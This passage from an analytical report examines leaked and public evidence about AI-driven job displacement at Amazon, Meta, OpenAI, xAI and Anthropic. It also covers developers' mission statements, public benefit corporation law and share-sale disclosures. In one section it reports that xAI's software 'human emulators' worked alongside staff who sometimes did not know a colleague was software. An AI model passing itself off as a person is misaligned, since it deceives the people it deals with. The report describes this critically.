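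This is close to gradual adaptation for people who already have jobs, since each of them leaves when it suits them, but it can be very sudden for the town's job seekers. A promise of no layoffs would not have helped the man in Stone Mountain, though a published hiring forecast might have persuaded him to look elsewhere months earlier.

Lower labour costs could account for most of the savings in the leaked figures. Amazon's robotics team expected to save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. If the number of jobs avoided rises evenly to 160,000 over those three years, Amazon avoids paying for about 240,000 years of work, and the expected savings equal $52,500 per year of work. A full-time worker on the starting wage at Amazon's most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, earns about $40,600 a year before payroll taxes and benefits.

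Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. It noted that it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but wouldn't say how many of those jobs were permanent. Udit Madan, who runs its worldwide operations, said the company had long used savings from automation to create other jobs, for example in rural delivery depots. He may be right, and the robotics team may have oversold its savings. But the projection of a flat workforce went beyond one group, because executives took it to the board. When they presented their automation plans in March 2024, the directors pressed them to do more with less. The documents can't show whether the robots will work as well as planned, or how many people the rest of the company will hire.

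Amazon's plans and its defenders' claims seem to conflict partly because they use different baselines. Fortune (2025) asked an interviewee whether a highly automated warehouse would need fewer people as its robots multiplied. He insisted that it could have a thousand employees or more, "not less", because robots would bring more orders, more errors for people to fix and more machines to maintain. According to the documents, Shreveport employed a quarter fewer people than it would have without automation, and the gap was projected to grow to about half. Both accounts could be true of the same building if it handles far more goods than before, but not of Stone Mountain, where Amazon's own analysts projected that output would rise and staff numbers would fall.

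Maintenance jobs pay better. Shreveport had more than 160 robotics technicians earning at least $24.45 an hour, while regular staff started at $19.50. But it employed about 2,000 people in total, which implies that it would have needed roughly 2,670 without the robots. Even counting the technicians, that is about 670 fewer jobs, or about four for each technician.

In the documents, Amazon staff also suggested avoiding the words "automation" and "A.I.", saying "advanced technology" instead, and replacing "robot" with "cobot", which implies a machine that collaborates with people. Some employees had worked on ways to "control the narrative" in Georgia, and the company had considered building an image as a "good corporate citizen" by taking part in parades and toy drives. Amazon denied insisting that executives avoid any terms and said its community work had nothing to do with automation. The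 suggestions are good evidence that some employees expected the plan to be unpopular, but weak evidence of a company-wide policy of concealment, since Amazon has said publicly that it has a million robots at work.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had been blunter in public. In a June 2025 memo to staff about generative AI, which Amazon also put on its website, he wrote that the company would need fewer people for some jobs and more for others, and that within a few years he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce". The memo, about office staff, forecast a fall in employment, while the leaked plans, about warehouses, forecast only an end to growth. Because they cover different workers, neither confirms nor contradicts the other. By April 2026 Amazon had cut 30,000 corporate jobs, nearly 10% of its white-collar workforce, according to Khaleej Times'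 *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The cuts match Jassy's forecast, though they don't prove that AI caused them.

### Meta's risk reviewers

Meta used to rely almost entirely on people to check whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by the American broadcaster NPR, reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions, keep people for complex cases and use a separate process for products in the European Union.

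The reply doesn't contradict the documents, since 90% of the assessments may well be low-risk. But the percentage is a poor guide to the effect on jobs. If a simple review takes one hour and a complex one takes ten, then 90 simple reviews take 90 hours and ten complex ones take 100, so automating the simple ones removes a little under half of the work. The leaked figure doesn't show how many reviewers Meta would still need, or whether they would catch as many problems.

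### The Zuckerberg recording

Later leaks concerned Meta's use of its own employees to train its models. In April 2026 the company told staff in the United States that it was installing software on their computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of their screens, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. According to memos that Reuters saw, Meta's models still performed poorly at simple tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the aim was a company where "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct, review and improve them.

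Platformer obtained screenshots of the internal argument that followed and reported on them in *The week that Meta employees became training data*. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta exempted European staff because of privacy and labour law, so workers' legal rights made much more difference here than the company's stated values.

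The recording comes from a company meeting on 30 April. More Perfect Union, a group that campaigns for workers, published part of it on 19 May, the day before Meta carried out about 8,000 layoffs. Johnson (2026), in *Zuck defends monitoring employees to win AI race in purported leaked audio*, wrote that Meta hadn't replied to questions or confirmed the clip was authentic. The clip is probably authentic, because Katie Paul of Reuters reported on the same meeting the day it took place, though she quoted other parts, and Zuckerberg's explanation on the recording closely follows what Meta's spokesman had already said publicly.

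Zuckerberg tells the staff that AI models learn "from watching really smart people do things". He says that other developers buy such examples from contractors, but that Meta's employees are on average significantly more intelligent than the people available through contractors, which should give Meta a large advantage. He also says Meta hasn't used the data for surveillance or to track performance.

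More Perfect Union, in a caption that Common Dreams reproduced, presented this as Zuckerberg telling employees "he's training AI on them ahead of mass layoffs". The caption has the order of events right, but it could easily lead readers to conclude that Meta was training replacements for the 8,000 people it was about to dismiss. Kotaku, which transcribed part of the answer, wrote that employees' skills had been used "unknowingly", although Meta had announced the programme nine days before the meeting.

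Reuters heard Zuckerberg give a different reason for the layoffs at that same meeting. He said computing and people were Meta's two big costs, and that spending more on computing left less for people. He also said that getting staff to work more efficiently with AI "is not the thing that's driving layoffs". If so, the 8,000 lost their jobs because Meta needed their salaries to pay for AI data centres, not because AI was doing their work.

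This explanation is incomplete because the cuts would save little compared with Meta's AI spending. Platformer reported that Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion that year on AI infrastructure, cut 8,000 jobs and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Even if each of those 14,000 positions cost $500,000 a year, a deliberately high guess, Meta would save $7 billion, or about 5% of the spending. Savings that small could still matter to a finance department. But Zuckerberg had also told investors on a recent earnings call that projects which once needed big teams could "now be accomplished by a single very talented person", while he told employees that this wasn't why their colleagues were leaving. He may have believed both, since software can raise output before managers cut staff because of it. He declined to rule out further cuts and said of the future, "we'll see how all this stuff trends".

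Staff resistance had some effect. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the tracking, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and some of them feared that Meta would use the data to build systems to replace them. In June the company let people pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations. Meta said participation would be optional if it resumed the programme.

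As of September 2026, Meta hadn't publicly explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it. On the recording, Zuckerberg says that Meta is using the data to feed "a very large amount of content" into its model, though he may have been describing a plan as if it were already under way. Nothing in the recording or the memos links the data to a particular lost job.

### Former bankers teaching OpenAI's models

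Unlike Meta, which used employees who couldn't refuse, OpenAI found people who chose to take part and paid them well. In *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, published by Bloomberg in October 2025, El Chmouri (2025) reported on documents about a project code-named Mercury. More than 100 former investment bankers, from firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, were teaching OpenAI's models to build the spreadsheets that banks use to value companies and plan deals. Junior analysts normally do this work, often working 80 or more hours a week.

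A person familiar with the project described how it worked. Applicants spent about 20 minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their résumés, then took tests on financial statements and modelling. Those who passed earned $150 an hour. Each week they were expected to write a prompt in plain terms and build one financial model to go with it, following industry conventions down to the width of margins. A reviewer sent back corrections, and the finished work went into OpenAI's systems.

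The report is fairly reliable, since El Chmouri had both documents and a source, and OpenAI didn't deny the project. Its spokesperson said that the company works with experts "to improve and evaluate the capability of our models across different domains", and that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay them. The common description of these experts as "hired by OpenAI" is therefore slightly inaccurate. The phrase "aims to replace entry-level tasks" is El Chmouri's description of the software, not a quotation from the documents. It is a natural reading of the project, but OpenAI's wording of the goal is unknown.

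Some experts in Paoli (2025), *Sam Altman’s OpenAI is coming for Wall Street’s grunt workers*, expected banks to keep their junior staff even if AI took over some of their tasks. The economist Shawn DuBravac thought firms would quickly try to automate 60–70% of the time analysts spend on lower-level tasks, but he could imagine headcounts staying mostly flat. If such tasks take up half of an 80-hour week and software removes 65% of them, an analyst has 54 hours of work left. The bank could let its analysts go home earlier, give them more deals, or keep the 80-hour week and employ about a third fewer of them. In a McKinsey survey of managers that Paoli cites, 29% expected AI to leave the number of employees in strategy and corporate finance unchanged over three years, 30% expected an increase, and slightly more than 30% expected a fall.

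Bankers may have reasons to help automate their own trade. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, whom Quartz quoted, pointed out that most junior bankers leave within about two years anyway and may then be happy to train a robot to do the job. The pay of $150 an hour, equivalent to about $300,000 a year, also exceeds most entry-level banking salaries. But next year's graduates, who might lose by the arrangement, have no say in it and get no share of the pay.

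OpenAI's project is not unusual. Johnson cites a January 2026 WIRED report that Handshake AI, a supplier to OpenAI, had begun asking freelancers to upload real work from past and current jobs, including contracts, financial models and code. OpenAI gave them a tool for removing confidential information. Lawyers warned that the practice was legally risky, perhaps partly because the work often belongs to an employer who never agreed to share it. The Information reported that Microsoft and xAI were also using their own employees to produce training data.

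### An engineer's account of xAI

In January 2026 Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at xAI, described the company's attempt to automate office work on the podcast *Relentless*. xAI was building what it called "human emulators", programs that imitate a white-collar worker at a computer. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human*, Ghori said some were already operating inside the company. They appeared on its organisation charts and dealt with staff, who sometimes didn't realise that a colleague was software.

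Ghori spoke openly under his own name, so this was not a leak in the ordinary sense, and it may have been authorised. He left xAI days later. Neither he nor the company confirmed a reason, according to *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights* (2026), though many people assumed this was because he had said too much. In his farewell post, he expressed "nothing but love" for his former team.

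Ghori's departure makes it less likely that the interview was a publicity exercise. In *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers*, Wayt and Holmes valued the interview because startups that promise to automate office work seldom describe the problems and awkward moments that arise when they try their own products. But it is one engineer's recollection, without supporting documents. A program can appear on an organisation chart and still work badly, and nothing Ghori is reported to have said establishes that xAI dismissed anyone or left a post empty because of such a program.

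Ghori worked on a project called Macrohard, and Musk had publicly announced in August 2025 that its purpose was to simulate a whole software company with AI. The new information in the podcast was that xAI had started trying this on its own staff, apparently without always telling them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

These disclosures all concern what companies build or how they treat their own workers. A leak in December 2025 instead concerned what a developer knows about other people's jobs and whether it tells them.

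WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. WIRED learned of the message from sources, and Cunningham declined to comment.

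Tom Cunningham is a serious witness. He has a doctorate in economics and previously worked at Facebook and Twitter, according to his staff page at METR, a nonprofit where he now helps measure what AI systems can do. At OpenAI he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. Before joining OpenAI, he had presumably seen how large technology companies handle awkward findings, so ordinary corporate caution is unlikely to have shocked him.

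Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo, which WIRED also obtained. He argued that OpenAI has to act as a responsible industry leader and should build solutions to AI's problems as well as publish on hard subjects. Futurism treated the affair as censorship. Kwon's argument can be read more kindly as a call for the company to address job losses instead of only counting them. But it could also justify holding back a worrying result until OpenAI has a remedy to announce. Governments and workers would then learn of the problem later. OpenAI publicly rejected the charge, and a spokesman described the team's work as rigorous analysis that covers disruption as well as benefits.

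Nobody has leaked a suppressed study, so outsiders can't tell from the message and the memo whether OpenAI blocked sound research, asked for revisions to weak research, or discouraged people from starting certain projects. Discouraging projects would leave almost no trace. OpenAI had published uncomfortable findings before, including the early study of workers' exposure to GPT-4, which its researchers helped to write. It now also runs a programme in which outside economists, such as Annie Liang of Northwestern University, join the team part-time to "lead their own work", as OpenAI puts it. This is encouraging, but the company still chooses whom to invite, and the programme won't be properly tested until one of these economists finds something the company dislikes.

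Even an unproved complaint affects how to read what OpenAI publishes. A run of reassuring papers is evidence that the effects on jobs are mild if the company releases everything its economists find, but it is much weaker evidence if the company may be filtering out the bad news. OpenAI could fairly easily restore the strength of that evidence by publicly registering its studies before it knows the results and promising to release them whatever the outcome.

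### Private and public wording compared

Private statements differ from public ones most in how specific they are. In public, executives talk about whole classes of work, such as "entry-level white-collar jobs", and often give no date. Amazon's planners wrote about a particular warehouse, 1,200 positions and a schedule. Workers can act on these details, but Amazon disclosed none of them before a newspaper obtained them.

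Leaked and public statements differ much less in tone than one might expect. Bosworth's memo about agents that do most of the work is milder than Suleyman's public prediction, two months earlier, that white-collar tasks would be fully automated. Zuckerberg's account of the tracking programme matched his spokesman's, apart from the flattery. In two cases the public version was harsher. Jassy forecast a smaller office workforce in a memo that anyone could read, and Zuckerberg stressed AI's ability to replace whole teams to investors and played it down to employees. A chief executive may have more reason to reassure staff than the public, because staff can resign, sign petitions or talk to reporters.

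Zuckerberg's remarks at Meta's all-staff meetings are best treated as another kind of public statement, because he expects them to leak. 404 Media's *'Everything I Say Leaks,' Zuckerberg Says in Leaked Meeting Audio* reports that he complained about this at an earlier meeting and told employees he would avoid some subjects because discussing them would destroy value. Amazon's working papers are more revealing because they were written for managers, apparently without the expectation that outsiders would read them.

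Leaks are also a skewed sample. Employees seldom risk their jobs to reveal that a company plans to hire more people, and few editors would print it. If a company has equal numbers of plans to expand and plans to cut, and a plan to cut is five times as likely to reach the press, five out of six leaked plans will be about cuts. Leakers also tend to come forward when they are angry, and the Meta recording appeared in the middle of a mass layoff through a group that campaigns for workers. Court exhibits have a different bias, since opposing lawyers choose them. But even though leakers and reporters look for contradictions between what a company says inside and outside, the material they have released contains few outright ones. This makes it look less likely that companies are systematically lying about the general direction of automation.

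One leak suggests disappointment with AI's progress rather than alarm about its power. tbreak's *Zuckerberg reportedly admits Meta’s AI push is falling short*, which relies on other outlets, describes a second leaked recording in which Zuckerberg said that progress had been slower than he expected. If the recording is genuine, he was less confident in front of his staff than on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, which gives some support to critics who think that forecasts of job losses also serve as advertising.

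None of the leaked material includes an AI developer's own estimate of how many people its customers will lay off. Amazon counted warehouse jobs it would not need to fill, and Meta counted its own layoffs. OpenAI's economists were best placed to make such an estimate for the wider economy, but only their complaints have become public.

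## Stated missions, legal duties and commercial pressure

Tom Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI's economic research was serious partly because OpenAI says it exists to benefit everyone. A company that existed only to make money would have no obvious reason to publish bad news about its product. Anthropic and Google DeepMind make similar promises, but none of these promises gives legal rights to people who may lose their work to AI. The same companies also need enormous revenues, and much of that money may come from employers who want to spend less on wages.

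### Workers in the mission texts

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" (quoted in Aaronson and Moreno, 2025, *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*). Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economically valuable work is roughly the work that employers pay for, so by this definition OpenAI will have built AGI when its systems can do most paid work better than people can.

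Such systems might still leave many people in work, for example if they cost more to run than a clerk's salary or if customers insisted on dealing with a person. But the definition describes what OpenAI is trying to build, so when Altman predicts that many jobs will disappear, he is partly predicting that his company will succeed. The mission refers to humanity as a whole and does not mention workers separately.

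Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, doesn't mention work either. The words "long-term" could even count against today's workers, since AI that makes people much richer in 2060 would serve humanity's long-term benefit even if a claims clerk who loses her job at 55 never earns as much again. Anthropic (2026) used a shorter version in the notice of its share sale, calling itself "dedicated to securing [AI's] benefits and mitigating its risks". The company decides whether those risks include job losses.

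Google's mission is "to organize the world's information", and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says it aims to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. xAI says it builds AI "to advance human comprehension and capabilities", which sounds like a promise to help workers rather than replace them. Its Macrohard project, which aims to simulate an entire software company, is hard to reconcile with that.

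Meta is the only one of the five to have publicly rejected the aim of replacing work. In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, meaning very capable AI that serves each user's own goals. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, want to direct such AI centrally towards "automating all valuable work". Meta's customers may still use its AI to automate work.

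| Developer | Stated aim | Does it mention workers? | Is replacing paid work part of the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | No | OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most paid work |
| Anthropic | Responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit | No | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Responsible AI that benefits humanity | No | Not stated |
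| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Only indirectly, through its remark on automation | Zuckerberg rejects it |
| xAI | AI that advances human comprehension and capabilities | No | Not stated, but Macrohard would replace a whole company's work |

Aaronson and Moreno also searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for people responsible for keeping such promises. None of the four named anyone on its staff, in its management or on its board who was accountable for responsible AI. In technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, they counted words they associated with responsibility, such as "fair" and "safety". They found 391 in almost 98,000 words, about 0.4%, and no uses of "public good" or "public interest". Engineers write these reports for other engineers, so the count is weak evidence of the companies' priorities. The researchers'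 own list is more revealing, because it contained no word for jobs or wages. Even these critics thought of responsible AI mainly in terms of how chatbots behave towards their users.

### What the law requires of directors

A mission on a website has little legal force. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but it wasn't legally binding, as Ortutay noted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by becoming public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says Delaware law requires the company's directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit purpose in its certificate of incorporation.

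A clerk who loses her job to Claude is plausibly someone whom Anthropic's conduct materially affects, but the directors can balance her interests against other people's and still decide against her. Delaware's statute protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and didn't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If Anthropic's board asked for a report on how many clerks a new claims agent would displace, discussed it for an hour and launched the product the next day, it would very probably have met its duty. It would probably also have met its duty if it had delayed the launch for a year so that insurers could retrain their staff, even if Anthropic lost $1 billion in sales as a result.

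The legal form therefore mostly permits directors to pursue the public benefit rather than requiring them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the value of this to Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers said the company was worth, he said, that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to spare directors that dilemma. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". That seems right, and directors also have the most reason at that point to interpret the benefit in a way that suits them.

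Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. A thousand displaced clerks could in principle qualify by investing $2,000 each. They would be suing on the company's behalf, so any damages would normally go to Anthropic.

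The statute also specifies that these provisions create no duty to the people the company affects. Displaced workers therefore have no claim against a developer under public benefit law, however badly the developer has weighed their interests. If an insurer dismisses a clerk, any right she has to notice or severance pay is against the insurer.

A Delaware public benefit corporation must, at least every two years, give its stockholders a statement on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts but not their results. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products may do to everyone else. It would cover, among other subjects, the loss of workers' skills, which he says Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention. Adding an estimate of job losses at Anthropic's customers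 would make the statement more useful to most clerks than a right to sue, because they could act on it before they were dismissed.

The other developers have given themselves fewer legal obligations. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations. xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, and it now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Texas corporation and states that Musk will control the outcome of matters that need shareholders' approval. On Friedman's view, what xAI's managers owe to workers would therefore depend mostly on what Musk wants.

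### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

Shareholders will rarely sue a company for making them too much money, so a mission depends heavily on who chooses the directors.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation has appointed the commercial company's board since a reorganisation in October 2025, when it held about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained commitments from OpenAI before allowing the reorganisation. Because of their involvement, a public official can challenge OpenAI's treatment of its mission, which no official could do at Meta. But the commitments concerned safety and the nonprofit's control, and a displaced worker who complains to an attorney general cannot make the office act.

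The foundation also has mixed incentives. It can fire directors who neglect the mission, but the money it has for charitable work depends largely on the value of its OpenAI shares. If OpenAI sells more software that replaces staff, the foundation gets richer. It could spend that wealth on the people who lost their jobs, but it has no legal duty to favor them over other causes, such as medical research.

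Anthropic separated control from financial interest more thoroughly. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and can remove a majority of its directors. Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The list doesn't include labour economics, although "public policy" could cover it.

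The Trust's power has limits. Anthropic's seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thought looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, the mission ultimately depends on the founders and staff, most of whom own stock. They may be unusually conscientious, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but workers outside Anthropic have no seat on the Trust and no vote.

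Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation a "bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation" and suggested that it might lead some investors to discount the stock. The comparison is misleading because OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI has the foundation as well. Investors showed little reluctance when Anthropic's shares went on sale.

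### The share sales and what Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. SpaceX had published its prospectus in May and sold shares in June. OpenAI had also filed for a sale by June but hasn't published a prospectus. In October, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that OpenAI's sale was now expected in 2027.

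Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists job displacement as a risk, along with the risk that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", eroding trust and destabilising the geopolitical order. Investors learn from this that inequality might provoke a reaction that hurts the business, but the disclosure includes no information for workers, such as clerks, about which occupations are at risk or when.

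ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's introduction to investors, which describes the ability to "reason, analyze, synthesize, decide, and create" as something a company can now produce at scale and supply on demand. Anthropic expects this to change every sector of the economy more than electricity or industrialisation did. The introduction may be the filing's most informative passage about jobs, because reasoning, analysing and deciding are most of what employers pay office staff to do. Anthropic is therefore offering investors a share in a development it lists elsewhere as a risk.

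Anthropic is franker about a conflict between its business and safety. Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that the company admits its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. If competition can make models advance faster than a full-time safety team can keep up with, it can certainly make them advance faster than a clerk who needs two years to train for another occupation can adapt.

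### Revenue, commitments and the market in wages

*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash charge. Mowshowitz explains that the charge arose because Anthropic's stock had risen, so it had to revalue notes it had issued. He puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion and calls the company profitable. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in another $16.8 billion and made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%.

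The pressure comes from what Anthropic has promised to spend. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and Mills at $750 billion, while the headline of Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) refers to a "$441 billion asterisk". The lower figure presumably leaves out some of the contracts. $800 billion is almost 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $67 billion a year. Some contracts require minimum payments whether or not customers want the computing power, and Anthropic warns that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. The board can delay a popular product for the sake of insurance clerks, but the company would still owe the money it has already agreed to pay.

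Anthropic could earn that money in ways that affect workers very differently. Suppose it needs $80 billion a year. If employers pay $12,000 a year for software that replaces a worker earning $60,000, Anthropic could earn the $80 billion by replacing about 6.7 million workers. If they instead pay $1,200 a year to give each employee an assistant, it needs about 67 million users, and perhaps none of them loses a job. These prices are invented, but they show why revenue alone is a poor measure of displacement. They also show why replacing workers is tempting, since Anthropic would earn ten times as much from each worker replaced as from each one assisted.

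In August 2026, *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan) described a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic would tell investors its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. A company's total addressable market is the yearly revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work that AI models could do. The investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan that the market for products that do a job from end to end is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

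Anthropic's claimed market is close to the American economy's annual output of $32.5 trillion, and the technology analyst Fred Hickey called the figure absurd. It is absurd as a revenue forecast, for the same reason as Mechanize's figure. SpaceX has claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, so inflated figures may just be common. Anthropic's reported sales target, close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, is less than 1% of its claimed market.

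Still, how the company reached the figure matters more than its size. Anthropic wrote in June that it was not seeking job displacement, and two months later it was reportedly preparing to measure its opportunity by the work its models could do. Both can be sincere, since a firm may hope that its customers use AI to expand and also want a share of whatever they save by cutting staff. But investors who buy shares because of a $30 trillion market will expect growth, and savings on wages are the easiest benefit for a salesman to quantify.

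### Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI's early years provide the best evidence of conflict between mission and money inside a developer. When it launched in 2015, its founders promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk, a co-founder who gave about $38 million, later sued, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves.

The exhibits included private notes that Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017. In one he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he worried about assuring Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, writing that if they became a "b-corp", or benefit corporation, three months later, "then it was a lie". At the trial in spring 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion.

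Brockman's private notes show that he was thinking about personal wealth while he ran a charity and that the thought of misleading Musk troubled him, but not that money decided the matter. Musk's own emails support OpenAI's defence that it could not have done the work on donations. In 2018 he told his co-founders that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and he had earlier sought control of a for-profit version.

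In May 2026 the advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge accepted its finding. OpenAI won, but the verdict didn't settle whether its leaders had broken a promise. The case is also discouraging for workers. Musk had given millions of dollars, had emails from the people who accepted the money, and could afford any lawyer. A claims clerk who sued would have only the word "humanity" in OpenAI's mission to rely on.

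### The $100 billion definition of AGI

OpenAI agreed on a second definition of AGI with Microsoft, its largest investor. Under their partnership, Microsoft's rights to new OpenAI technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, so both companies had a large financial stake in the definition. In December 2024, The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

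OpenAI could meet either the charter's definition of AGI or the contract's without meeting the other. If competition forced the price of AI down to the cost of running it, OpenAI's systems might do nearly all paid work and never earn $100 billion. Or OpenAI might earn that much from advertising and entertainment while most people kept their jobs. The first case would be a crisis for workers, but it would not have counted as AGI under the contract.

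Lawyers need terms that a court can measure, and profit is far easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", so it would be unfair to conclude from the clause that OpenAI's leaders secretly think AGI means money. But the clause did weaken a safeguard. OpenAI had presented the cut-off as a way to keep a commercial partner from controlling the most powerful technology, yet under the reported term the cut-off would come only after Microsoft and the other early investors could expect their full return. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

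### Whether revenue serves the mission

Developers answer that they need revenue to pursue their missions. OpenAI made this argument in 2019, when it set up a commercial arm because donations couldn't pay for enough computing power. Anthropic argues that it needs leading models to study their dangers and influence how the industry handles them. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics believe public ownership will now test this commitment.

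The argument is sound about the need for money. Musk and his opponents agreed on that need, and nobody has built a leading model on charitable gifts. But a company can use the same argument to justify almost any sale, because there is always a larger model to pay for. One way to test the argument is to look for cases where the company gave up revenue because its mission required it.

At least one costly decision by Anthropic is good evidence that its mission can outweigh revenue. According to Nolan, the company refused to allow the American government every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August,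 but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute may drive away other customers. No developer is known to have made a comparable sacrifice for workers, which would be to delay or restrict a profitable product because too many people would lose their jobs at once.

The argument that revenue funds the mission also has a weakness when applied to helping workers that it doesn't have for safety research. Revenue from a coding assistant can pay for research into dangerous models without adding much to the danger. But when the revenue comes from replacing clerks, every sale that helps fund the mission also increases the number of people who need help.

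A developer's profit would cover very little of what displaced workers lose. If an insurer pays $12,000 a year for software that replaces a clerk earning $60,000, a developer with an 11% operating margin makes $1,320 a year on the sale, about 2% of the clerk's salary. The insurer keeps the other $48,000 or passes some of it on to customers through lower premiums. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which could be worth far more than a year's profit, but the gift would be made once, while the lost salary recurs every year. A developer that wanted to protect the clerk would therefore do more by influencing when and how its customers replace people, or by supporting a tax on the gains, than by donating its profit.

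## What developers have proposed and done for displaced workers

Developers have mostly tried to help displaced workers by publishing research and donating money. Anthropic and OpenAI have also proposed taxes that would fall partly on their own industry, but they won't have to pay them until a legislature enacts them.

### Publishing data on AI and jobs

Since February 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has tracked how people in different occupations and industries use Claude. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. Unlike an exposure score, it also accounts for whether customers will insist on a person and whether lower prices will increase demand. A claims clerk can learn more from it than from Anthropic's prospectus, because it deals with particular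 occupations.
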